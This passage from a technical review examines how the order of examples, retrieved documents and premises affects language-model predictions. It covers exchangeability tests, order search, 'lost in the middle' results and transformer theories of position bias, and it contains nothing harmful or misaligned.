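A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so reordering the data leaves this probability unchanged. The learner's prediction for the next observation is $P(z_1,\dots,z_{n+1})/P(z_1,\dots,z_n)$. Reordering the first $n$ observations changes neither the numerator nor the denominator, so the prediction stays the same. De Finetti's theorem gives the converse. Under mild conditions, any predictor that treats an unlimited sequence as exchangeable makes the same predictions as some Bayesian learner of this kind.

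For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 80 percent or 20 percent of the time, and both are equally likely at first. The table shows the learner's probability that the coin favors heads (H) as the learner sees two heads and one tail (T) in different orders.

| Tosses | Start | After 1 toss | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, H, T | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| H, T, H | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
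| T, H, H | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The intermediate beliefs differ, but all three orders end at 0.80, so the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is $0.8\cdot0.8+0.2\cdot0.2=0.68$ in each case.

### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Given the same data, a prediction for the next observation must equal the prediction for any later one:

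$$P(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=P(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n).$$

In the coin example, the learner could imagine the fourth toss before predicting the fifth. It imagines heads with probability 0.68, which would raise its prediction to about 0.765, and tails with probability 0.32, which would lower it to 0.50. The average prediction is still $0.68\cdot0.765+0.32\cdot0.50\approx0.68$. Imagined data contain no new information, so they can't change the prediction on average.

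The researchers run this test by giving a language model a series of observations, letting it generate many continuations and checking whether the generated values drift. A clear drift rules out exchangeability, but the absence of drift doesn't prove it, because the martingale property is weaker than exchangeability.

When given 50 coin-like observations and asked to continue with 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Deviations were more common with continuations of 100. When the data were 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a verbal version about patients with a symptom and a disease.

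Suppose a company running a clinical trial has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a model to predict the rest. If the model's predictions aren't exchangeable, the drug's estimated benefit can depend on whether the model predicts patient 51 or patient 100 first, even though that order has no medical meaning.

These tests refute the hypothesis that the models make exact Bayesian predictions from exchangeable data, but they don't measure how much accuracy the models lose by deviating from those predictions. Small errors also accumulate in long continuations, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. If a model has a 1 percent chance of departing from the Bayesian prediction at each step, it has a 22 percent chance of departing at least once over 25 steps and a 63 percent chance over 100.

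Chlon and colleagues reply that a predictor can violate exchangeability and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian one. On coin-like data with 256 observations, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss exceeded the Bayesian predictor's by 0.020 bits per prediction, and the 14B version's by 0.011, after a small adjustment that keeps every probability above zero. For comparison, the best possible predictor of a fair coin has a log loss of one bit per toss.

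With so many observations, the share of ones in the data predicts about as well as the Bayesian rule, so a small loss isn't evidence of Bayesian learning in particular. Short series better distinguish the two. After four observations, the models' predictions, averaged over orders, were closer to the Bayesian rule than to the raw share, which gives zero probability to anything that hasn't occurred yet.

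Low average loss also limits how much order can matter, but not very tightly. Chlon and colleagues prove that if $q$ and $q'$ are the predictions for two random orders and $b$ is the Bayesian prediction, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{TV}(q,q')^2\big]\le 2\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q)\big].$$

For two outcomes, TV is the difference between the two predicted probabilities of a one, and KL is the extra loss in nats. An extra loss of 0.020 bits is 0.014 nats, so the root-mean-square difference between two orders can be as large as $\sqrt{0.028}\approx0.17$. This is an upper limit, not a measurement, but a shift of 17 percentage points could easily reverse a close decision. The reply is therefore a good defense of the models' average predictions, but not of any individual decision.

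### Searching for a good order

A developer can search for an order that works well. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders and kept the one with the highest accuracy on labeled development questions. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach 98 percent of the accuracy of the best order in hindsight, and about 250 labeled questions were enough to choose among them.

Random search gets harder as the number of examples grows, since 16 examples have about 21 trillion orders. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, therefore learn which orders are promising. They give each example $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and build an order by drawing one example at a time from those that remain, with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. The result is the Plackett–Luce distribution,

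$$P(\pi)=\prod_{r=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\theta_{\pi(r)}}}{\sum_{j=r}^{n}e^{\theta_{\pi(j)}}} ,$$

where $\pi(r)$ is the example in place $r$. With three examples and equal scores, every order has a probability of 1/6. If the first example's $e^{\theta}$ is twice that of the others, it comes first half of the time.

The search starts with equal scores, samples a batch of orders, and measures their accuracy on labeled data. It keeps the best 20 percent, adjusts the scores to make similar orders more likely, and repeats. At the end, it samples orders from the learned distribution and picks the one that does best on separate validation data. A single set of scores can't represent a rule such as "if example 3 comes first, example 7 should come second", so one version combines four sets.

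The table shows the accuracy of that version with 16 examples. "Random search" is the best of an equal number of randomly sampled orders.

| Model and task | Original order | Random search | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, movie reviews | 91.8 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Subj | 76.6 | 79.7 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of five tasks | 73.4 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, movie reviews | 92.1 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
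| Llama 3.1 8B, Subj | 84.1 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of five tasks | 73.5 | 77.0 | 78.7 |

Random search produces much of the improvement, especially for Llama. The entropy method from 2021 added about one point to Llama's average and nothing to Qwen's. But Batorski and Swoboda describe that method as favoring confident predictions, whereas Lu and colleagues' original favors high entropy, so this may not be a fair test of the original.

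The main objection to order search is that it exploits the model's dependence on order without removing it. The chosen order raises average accuracy, but the model would still answer some questions differently if the same examples came in another order. Batorski and Swoboda's method also needs labeled data and a new search for each task, and the earlier results suggest that an order that works well for one model can work badly for another.

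If a developer always uses the same order, users won't see answers change because the examples were rearranged, but the answers still depend on which order the developer chose. Reducing that dependence requires a different approach, such as averaging predictions over several orders or training the model on shuffled examples.

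## How much does the order of documents and premises matter?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program scores the passages in a collection, such as Wikipedia, for relevance to a user's question and returns the best ones. Software adds them to the prompt, and the language model uses them to answer. A useful passage can appear anywhere in the list, so a dependable model should be able to use it in any position.

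### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested the effect of document position with 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with one gold document, a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, and 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the passages a search program rated most relevant among those without the answer. The researchers moved the gold document through the list and counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer. The table gives the percentage of correct responses with 20 documents in total.

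| Model | No documents | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gold document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 points when the document containing the answer moved from first to tenth place, then partly recovered toward the end, forming a U-shaped curve. With the answer in tenth place, the model did worse than with no documents. Even in 2023, the effect was much smaller for some other models. Accuracy varied across positions by only 4.2 points for Claude-1.3 and 4.5 points for MPT-30B-Instruct.

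Models may favor the top of the list because search engines put the best results first. To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the gold document came first and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, but the U shape remained. The models may have ignored the statement, so the test doesn't completely rule out the explanation.

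The effect also appeared in a task that requires no understanding of text. The prompt contained up to 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given one. The 16K version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6 percent when the requested pair was in the worst position. When the researchers put the requested identifier before the list as well as after it, the model scored 100 percent. Repeating the question in the same way made little difference in the document task.

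### Newer models and longer prompts

Li and colleagues, who moved the correct option from A to D in their 2026 study, also moved a gold document through the same five places in a list of 20 documents. They used 500 questions per language and turned off extended reasoning. The table gives the position spreads in percentage points.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
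| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The English spreads are so small that chance could explain many of them. Even if no position were better than another, the expected spread with 500 questions and five positions would be about 2.3 points, assuming that for any two positions, the model answers 10 percent of the questions correctly in only one. Still, most models did best with the gold document near the beginning or end, so a weak U-shaped pattern probably remains.

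Easier distractors, as well as better models, may explain the improvement since 2023. Li and colleagues chose their distractors at random, so most had nothing to do with the question, while the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues used the most relevant passages available. When Liu and colleagues tried random distractors, accuracy rose for every model, although position still mattered.

The 20 documents in the 2023 experiment came to about 3,000 tokens, which is also short by current standards. *HELMET* (2024) placed the relevant item at six depths in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, roughly 40 times as long. Models generally did best when the item was near the end. In long prompts, they often did better with it in the middle than at the beginning, so performance no longer followed a U-shaped curve. The models it tested are now old, and small spreads with 20 documents don't show how current models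 behave at 128,000 tokens.

### One relevant document or several

Moving one gold document tests whether a model can find a single passage at any position, but many questions need more than one passage. To say where the director of a film was born, a model might need one document that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. Two such documents can be placed in 20 positions in 20 · 19 = 380 ways, which differ in where the documents are, how far apart they are and which comes first, and a test with a single gold document covers none of these combinations.

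Shuffling the whole list changes all of this at once, so the result is harder to interpret. Guan and colleagues shuffled the candidate passages for 19,690 search queries and asked models to pick the most relevant one. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.49 to 0.45 for GPT-4o and from 0.48 to 0.43 for GPT-4o mini. A random order can lower the average only if the original order was favorable, perhaps because it put relevant passages in positions that had more influence on the models' answers. The test can't separate the effect of moving the relevant passages from the effect of rearranging the competing ones.

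The 2026 audit of 18 models found average flip rates of 41 percent for evidence passages and 26 percent for ranked documents, far above the position spreads that Li and colleagues found. Flip rates are usually higher than position spreads, and several of the shuffled documents in the audit may also have mattered.

When documents contradict each other, a model may settle the conflict by their order. Li and colleagues give indirect evidence that conflicts cause errors. They examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more positions with extended reasoning than without it. In about 25 of them, the version without extended reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting information. But neither they nor Liu and colleagues swapped two contradictory documents to see whether the answer changed. Researchers running such a test would need to specify whether the order is arbitrary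 or reflects a search ranking.

### Premises in a proof

Solving a logic problem usually requires several premises, but their order doesn't affect what follows from them. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) uses problems written with made-up words, with facts such as "Alice is fum" and rules such as "If fum, then wozz". The model had to prove a conclusion, and its proof counted as wrong if it invented even one fact or rule.

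The researchers compared each order of the rules with the order in which a proof uses them. If $C$ pairs of rules stand in the same relative order as in the proof and $D$ pairs stand in the opposite order, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Rules in proof order have $\tau=1$, and rules in exactly the reverse order have $\tau=-1$. Twelve rules form 66 pairs, so $\tau=0$ means that 33 pairs are reversed. The table shows the share of correct proofs for problems that contain only the 12 rules needed, with 200 problems per cell.

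| Model | Proof order | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Every model did best with the premises in proof order, but other orders affected the models differently. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the list moved further from proof order, while GPT-4-turbo did better with a complete reversal than with τ = 0.5. Order mattered more for longer proofs. With four rules, shuffling lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

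Many of the errors came from applying the rules in the order listed. When the next rule needed a fact the model hadn't yet derived, the model often made it up. PaLM 2-L made up facts in 8.5 percent of problems when the rules were in proof order and in 30 percent when they were reversed.

A further experiment separates position from order. Chen and colleagues added ten irrelevant rules and placed the relevant ones at the beginning, middle or end of the list, in different orders. For PaLM 2-L and eight relevant rules, the results were:

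| Place of the relevant rules | Proof order | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 68.0% | 40.0% | 45.5% |
| Middle | 67.0% | 39.0% | 44.5% |
| End | 67.0% | 40.0% | 45.5% |

Moving the relevant rules to a different part of the prompt changed accuracy by at most one point, while reordering them relative to each other changed it by up to 28 points. These prompts had at most 300 tokens, so position could still matter in longer ones.

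### Word problems

Chen and colleagues also built R-GSM, a set of 220 school math problems, each in two versions with different sentence orders. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1 percent on the original version to 85.0 percent on the reordered one, and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 67.3 to 51.8 percent. These drops probably overstate the effect of a random order, because a program tried different orders until one made a model fail, and the annotators rewriting the problems could use that order if it preserved the answer.

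Some of these reorderings are also misleading, because people usually tell events in the order they happened. In one reordered problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, spends half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The text then mentions that he lost 10 bills on the way home. The wording still determines the right answer. He had 40 bills after the loss and 20 after the spending, and tripling that money gave him $1,200, or 240 five-dollar bills. One model subtracted the 10 bills at the end and answered 290. Overlooking the order of events accounted for 45 percent of GPT-4-turbo's new errors.

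### Later tests of premise order

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) used puzzles about a line of 4 to 1,024 people. The premises compare neighbors, as in "Amy is in front of Bob", and the question asks about the two people at the ends. The table shows accuracy and, after the slash, the share of answers that matched those to the original prompt.

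| Second prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 93.4% / 96.4% | 95.0% / 93.7% |
| Premises reshuffled | 93.2% / 92.6% | 93.6% / 91.1% |
| Premises reworded, same order | 84.1% / 80.2% | 82.4% / 81.4% |

Compared with sending the same prompt again, reshuffling lowered agreement by only 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.6 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Rewording every premise, for instance as "Bob is behind Amy", lowered it much more. Jiang and Zhai compared two random orders and didn't test the order of a proof, so these results don't refute the 2024 findings. A single premise can also reveal the answer to these puzzles without a chain of deductions, because the person at the front is never behind anyone.

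Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, remain sensitive to order in harder puzzles. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer et al., 2026) tested four such models on lists of either-or conditions, such as "either Ann is on the blue team or Bob is on the red team". The task was to determine whether all the conditions could hold together and, if so, to give an assignment that satisfied them. Shuffling the list significantly changed performance in all four families of problems. In one family it helped, possibly because adjacent conditions had led the models to take a wrong approach too early.

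Another family of problems has two groups of conditions and one condition that connects them. Moving only the connecting condition had no significant effect. According to Es-sebbani and colleagues, models often restated the problem as an unordered set before solving it. As with PaLM 2-L, testing only the position of one item would have missed the effect of shuffling the whole list.

The best order also varies between models, even with two premises. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), putting the specific premise before the general one raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0 to about 80 percent on one type of inference but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), shuffling a set of statements helped GPT-4o and hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reversed their ranking. GPT-4o worked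 through the statements from top to bottom, and in one example the shuffled order suited this method.

### Are shuffled premises simply harder?

People find some orders harder too. Chen and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which people more easily concluded "not P" from "if P, then Q" and "not Q" when "not Q" came first. Order made no significant difference to the simpler inference from "P" to "Q". Other research found that people prefer an order in which each new premise leads to an immediate conclusion. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reversing the premises significantly reduced human-like fallacies in most of the models, much as it often does in people. Chen and colleagues consider models far more sensitive to order than people, but they didn't give people the same 12-rule problems.

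The order of premises can affect how hard a problem is without affecting the answer. Suppose A is true and the rules are "if A, then B", "if B, then C" and "if C, then D". A program that reads the rules once, in this order, derives D. If the rules are reversed, it derives only B on the first reading, C on the second and D on the third. A program that rereads the rules until it learns nothing new reaches the same conclusions in every order, though some orders take longer. If it stops after one reading, its answers depend on the order.

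Greater difficulty can explain why a model's answer changes with the order, but order-independence still requires the same answer in every order. The model may spend more effort on some orders than on others. If effort is limited, a weaker requirement could let the model report that it found no proof in the harder orders, as long as it never gives incompatible answers. GPT-4-turbo would fail even this weaker requirement. At τ = 0.5, it wrongly claimed in 10.5 percent of the problems that the conclusion could not be proved, although it almost never did so when the premises were in proof order.

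Order seems to matter much less once the deductions are complete. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of finished reasoning chains and had models extract the final answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't change. This fits the idea that a poor order mainly hinders the derivation, though a finished chain may also state the answer outright.

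A model can solve such problems while still representing order internally. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* measured how distinctly models of 1 to 8 billion parameters represent different orders of the same rules. More accurate models tended to represent the orders more distinctly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86. The weakest correlation was no longer statistically significant after accounting for model size, and none shows that distinct representations cause better reasoning. But keeping track of each rule's position could help a model find the one it needs next.

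## Why do transformers treat positions differently?

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces position bias to the causal mask and the position encoding, the only two parts of a transformer that make its output depend on order. Removing the position encoding doesn't make a model order-independent, because the mask alone is enough to make the output depend on order, as in the simplified network given "tea milk rice ?".

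This explains why order can matter, but not why models favor some positions over others. Theorists of position bias try to explain that by calculating how much each position contributes to the last token's final vector, which the model uses to predict its answer.

### A calculation with four tokens

In the simplified network, token $i$ gives the weight $1/i$ to itself and to each earlier token. For four tokens, the weights form the matrix

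$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last row shows each token's influence on the last one after one layer, which is 1/4 for all of them. In the second layer, the last token averages over four vectors that are already averages. The first token supplied all of the first vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its influence is now

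$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac{25}{48}.$$

The same calculation gives 13/48 for the second token, 7/48 for the third and 3/48 for the last. Together with the first token's weight, these form the bottom row of $M^2$. Multiplying the four weights by the inputs 12, 0, 6 and 6 and adding the results gives the 7.5 of the earlier example.

The simplified network left out residual connections. If a token's own vector and the attention output each count for half, the matrix for one layer is $N=\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12 M$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the matrix for two layers is $N^2=\tfrac14I+\tfrac12M+\tfrac14M^2$.

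| Influence on the last token | 1st token | 2nd | 3rd | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| One layer, with residual | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Two layers, with residual | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |

With two layers and residual connections, influence is highest at the two ends, much like the U-shaped accuracy curve for documents. But at the right end, influence rises only at the last token. In a real prompt, that token usually belongs to fixed text such as "Answer:", and the segments come before it, where influence only falls from earlier to later positions.

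### Depth favors early tokens

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the bias toward the beginning doesn't depend on equal weights. One can trace the last token's vector back through the layers by choosing a source token at each layer with a probability equal to its attention weight. The mask allows the path to stay put or move to an earlier token. Once the path reaches the first token, it stays there, because that token can attend only to itself. Softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, so the path has some chance of jumping to the first token at every layer, and with enough layers it almost certainly ends there.

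In the four-token example without residuals, the first token's influence is 25 percent after one layer, 52 percent after two, 85 percent after four and 99 percent after eight. If each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, the first token's influence grows more slowly but still approaches 100 percent.

Relative position encodings can pull the other way. One of them, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score, equal to a constant $m$ times the distance between the two tokens. After $t+1$ layers, the influence of a token $x$ places back is then, up to constant factors,

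$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}.$$

The first factor counts the paths between the two tokens, and the second is the penalty along each path. Their product peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. With $m=0.8$, the value in the paper's experiments, each additional layer moves the peak about 0.8 tokens farther back. Wu and colleagues derive a similar but weaker effect for rotary encoding, assuming that only its slowest rotations matter and that queries and keys nearly align before rotation.

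One test used small attention networks that had to find the label of a matching item in a list of eight. In training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position. The trained networks were still biased toward the beginning of the list, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks. ALiBi and rotary encoding both reduced it, ALiBi more strongly.

The theory doesn't explain why real language models often do well with information at the end of the context too. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) report in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that Wu and colleagues themselves identified this mismatch as an open problem.

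### Residual connections preserve late tokens

The proof by Wu and colleagues leaves out residual connections. Herasimchyk and colleagues add them by describing layer $t$ with the matrix

$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_tA^{(t)},$$

where $A^{(t)}$ contains the attention weights and $\lambda_t$ is the share of the new vector that comes from attention. The product of these matrices gives each token's influence. Assuming that later tokens never put more weight on the start of the sequence than earlier tokens do, three results follow. Each additional layer shifts the last token's sources toward the beginning, stronger residual connections shift them toward the end, and so does a position encoding that favors nearby tokens. Depending on the balance, the result can be a U, but it doesn't have to be.

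With unlimited depth, every token keeps some influence on its own final vector if the sum of the $\lambda_t$ is finite. Otherwise, the final vectors depend only on the first token. The sum is infinite for any constant share, however small, so residual connections can slow the collapse without preventing it.

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predictions with ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters on three collections of text. They measured gradient influence, which is how much a tiny change in an input token's vector changes the probability of the predicted next token. They measured the difference between two influence profiles as the average distance influence would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the sequence length.

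| Prediction | Average distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.62 |
| Attention and residual count half each | 0.60 |
| Share of attention measured in each layer | 0.09 |

For a sequence of 256 tokens, these distances correspond to about 158, 153 and 23 places. Including residual connections hardly helps unless their strength is right. The researchers estimated that strength from the lengths of the vectors before and after each attention step, without using the influence they wanted to predict.

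The evidence is strongest for the five models with ALiBi, because their predictions used only the mask, the fixed distance penalties and the measured shares, and nothing the attention heads had learned. The predictions for the five models with rotary encoding used averages of the trained models' own attention patterns, so they already include learned behavior. In a separate test, the researchers changed the strength of the attention step in six models. The theory correctly predicted whether influence would move toward the beginning or the end in all 24 comparisons.

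### The shape before training

Chowdhury (2026, *Lost in the Middle at Birth*) cites an earlier version of the theory's paper, which reported rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 between the theory's predictions and measurements from trained models. Chowdhury objects that such measurements can't show whether the shape comes from the architecture or from training, and therefore studies networks with random weights.

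In such a network, queries and keys are unrelated, so their dot products are close to zero and each token attends about equally to everything it can see. That is the matrix $M$ from the example, with more rows. For a long prompt and $H$ layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at a fraction $x$ of the way through is proportional to

$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1},$$

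where 1 is the level at which all positions would have equal influence. With one layer, the curve is flat at 1. With two, it is 2.3 a tenth of the way through, 0.7 in the middle and 0.1 at nine tenths. If attention accounts for a share $\alpha$ of each layer's result and the residual connection for the rest, the curve becomes

$$\sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom Hr\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\rho_r(x),$$

plus a spike of size $(1-\alpha)^H$ at the last token. Each term covers the paths that pass through attention in $r$ layers and skip it in the others.

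Chowdhury measured gradient influence in an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers and 0.5 billion parameters, using prompts of 2,048 tokens. The measurements had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formula. Removing rotary encoding made almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.99 between the results with and without it. Influence had the same general shape in untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers, which use absolute position encodings.

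These tests confirm that a U-shaped influence profile can exist before training, but they support less than the paper claims. Rotary encoding has no effect before training because rotating a vector with a random direction gives another vector with a random direction. Training makes queries and keys related, so this argument doesn't apply to trained models.

The "dead zone" that Chowdhury also describes in the middle, where influence is on the order of $1/(H-1)!$, occurs only without residual connections. With them, the first term of the sum is $H\alpha(1-\alpha)^{H-1}$ at every position. For 24 layers and $\alpha=0.05$, this is 0.37, more than a third of the level for equal influence. In the untrained Qwen2, the highest influence was about 100 times the lowest, far less than a factor of 23!, which is about $2.6\cdot10^{22}$.

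The shape of the right arm also doesn't explain an advantage for the last document in a list, because influence never rises from one position to the next until the last token, as in the four-token example. Herasimchyk and colleagues similarly object that the formula gives a falling curve and an isolated point at the end instead of a broad U. In the trained Qwen2, the high influence at the end covered the last 10 to 15 percent of the prompt, but Chowdhury attributes this widening to training.

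### From influence to answers

Gradient influence measures how strongly a model reacts to a small change in its input, while a retrieval test measures whether the model finds and returns the right fact, so a model may not make good use of a token with high influence. For example, it could react strongly to a formatting mark that contains no facts, and weakly to a document in the middle that it still reads correctly. Chowdhury explicitly doesn't equate influence with retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between the two to future work.

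Results from newer models also suggest that the connection between architecture and position sensitivity is weak. In 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, moving the relevant document through a list of 20 changed the Qwen3 models' accuracy in English by only 2 to 7 points, even though these models are causal transformers with residual connections.

A model's position bias before training does not determine its bias afterward. When Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on lists in which the answer was always in the middle, those with position encodings learned to favor the middle. Chowdhury argues that ordinary training is unlikely to remove the low point in the middle, because middle positions receive weaker gradients and the model therefore learns to use them more slowly. In the trained Qwen2, the highest influence of any position was about 1,000 times the lowest, compared with about 100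 times before training. The low point also deepened when Chowdhury trained a new model for 100 steps, but this run used only 50 documents and is weak evidence about full-scale training.

### What models learn from their data

Wu and colleagues obtained a U-shaped accuracy curve only when the training data favored both the first and the last position. The curve didn't appear when the answer was equally likely to be anywhere, or when it was always first, always in the middle or always last. Networks with only a causal mask learned the advantage at the beginning but not the one at the end, which required a position encoding.

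Ordinary text might have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues note that people remember the beginning and end of a list best, and suggest that writers may therefore put critical information there. A model trained on such text would lower its prediction error by attending more to both ends. This is still a hypothesis for large language models, because the experiment used artificial lists of eight items.

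Architecture explains biases toward particular answer options even less completely. In 2023 tests by Zheng and colleagues, causal transformers such as llama-30B and falcon-inst-40B preferred different options. The bias in gpt-3.5-turbo was mostly toward particular option labels, which a theory based only on position can't explain.

One possible cause is the frequency of the letters in training text. Suppose B is the correct answer to 30 percent of the multiple-choice questions a model sees in training, and the other three letters share the rest equally. If the model then considers A and B equally well supported by a new question, the best prediction from its training data gives B a probability of

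$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.233}\approx0.56$$

compared with 0.44 for A. If the evidence favors A by 20 to 1, the same preference still leaves A at 94 percent. A frequency bias would therefore change answers mainly when the model is uncertain, as several experiments have found for option order. But those experiments didn't trace the preferred letters back to counts in the training data, so this cause is plausible and unproven.

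### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content, usually the first one in the prompt. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found a layer of Qwen2.5-3B in which one head gave the first token 99 percent of its attention on average. The first token can't summarize the text that follows, because the mask lets it attend only to itself. When the researchers tried to predict a text's topic from the vectors at the strongest sinks, they did no better than chance.

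Wu and colleagues attribute sinks to the mask, since the first token can reach every other token directly or indirectly. They support this with earlier experiments in which models with a sliding window had a sink at the first token of the whole text, not of each window. But their theorem is about influence accumulated over many layers, whereas a sink receives most of the attention within a single layer. In an untrained network with equal attention weights, the first token accumulates this influence without being a sink.

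Training seems to determine which token becomes the sink. Many models put a special start marker before every text. When Ruscio and colleagues moved this marker eight places later in Llama-3.2-1B, a sink formed at its new position and received 92 percent of the attention in the strongest head. When they replaced the marker with an uncommon word, the first position received less than 5 percent.

Attention sinks don't automatically favor the first segment. If every prompt begins with the same marker or instructions, reordering the options doesn't change the first token. Qwen2.5-3B, however, has no start marker, so any token can be first. In one of its heads, the identity of the first token explained 91 percent of the variation in the main component of the head's output. In such a model, reordering a list at the start of a prompt could change a signal that reaches all later tokens.

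### How much is due to rotary encoding?

Researchers disagree about whether the mask or rotary encoding is more responsible for position bias, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Networks | What it measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury | Untrained Qwen2 | Gradient influence | Rotary encoding has almost no effect |
| Wu and colleagues | Small networks trained on artificial lists | Retrieval accuracy | The mask favors the beginning; rotary encoding weakens this |
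| Wang and colleagues | Trained Llama 3 models | Accuracy with retrieved documents | The mask generally favors distant content, rotary encoding nearby content |
| Ruscio and colleagues | Trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models | Attention scores | Absolute position enters through the mask and the residual stream |

The first result doesn't contradict the second and third, because rotary encoding can be irrelevant with random weights but important after training. Chowdhury concludes that modifying rotary encoding only treats a symptom, but that conclusion doesn't follow from a test on an untrained network.

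Wang and colleagues separated the two causes by blocking attention between documents while keeping rotary encoding. They attributed the change in accuracy to the mask and the remaining dependence on position to rotary encoding. This division is rough because the model was never trained with attention between documents blocked, and the remaining dependence could include patterns learned from text. The curves also had exceptions to the general pattern.

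Li cautioned in a survey of position encodings that rotary encoding may not necessarily favor nearby tokens. According to *LLM Biases* (2026), its formula can favor near or far tokens, depending on the queries and keys. Wu and colleagues avoid this in their proof by assuming rotations too small to complete half a turn.

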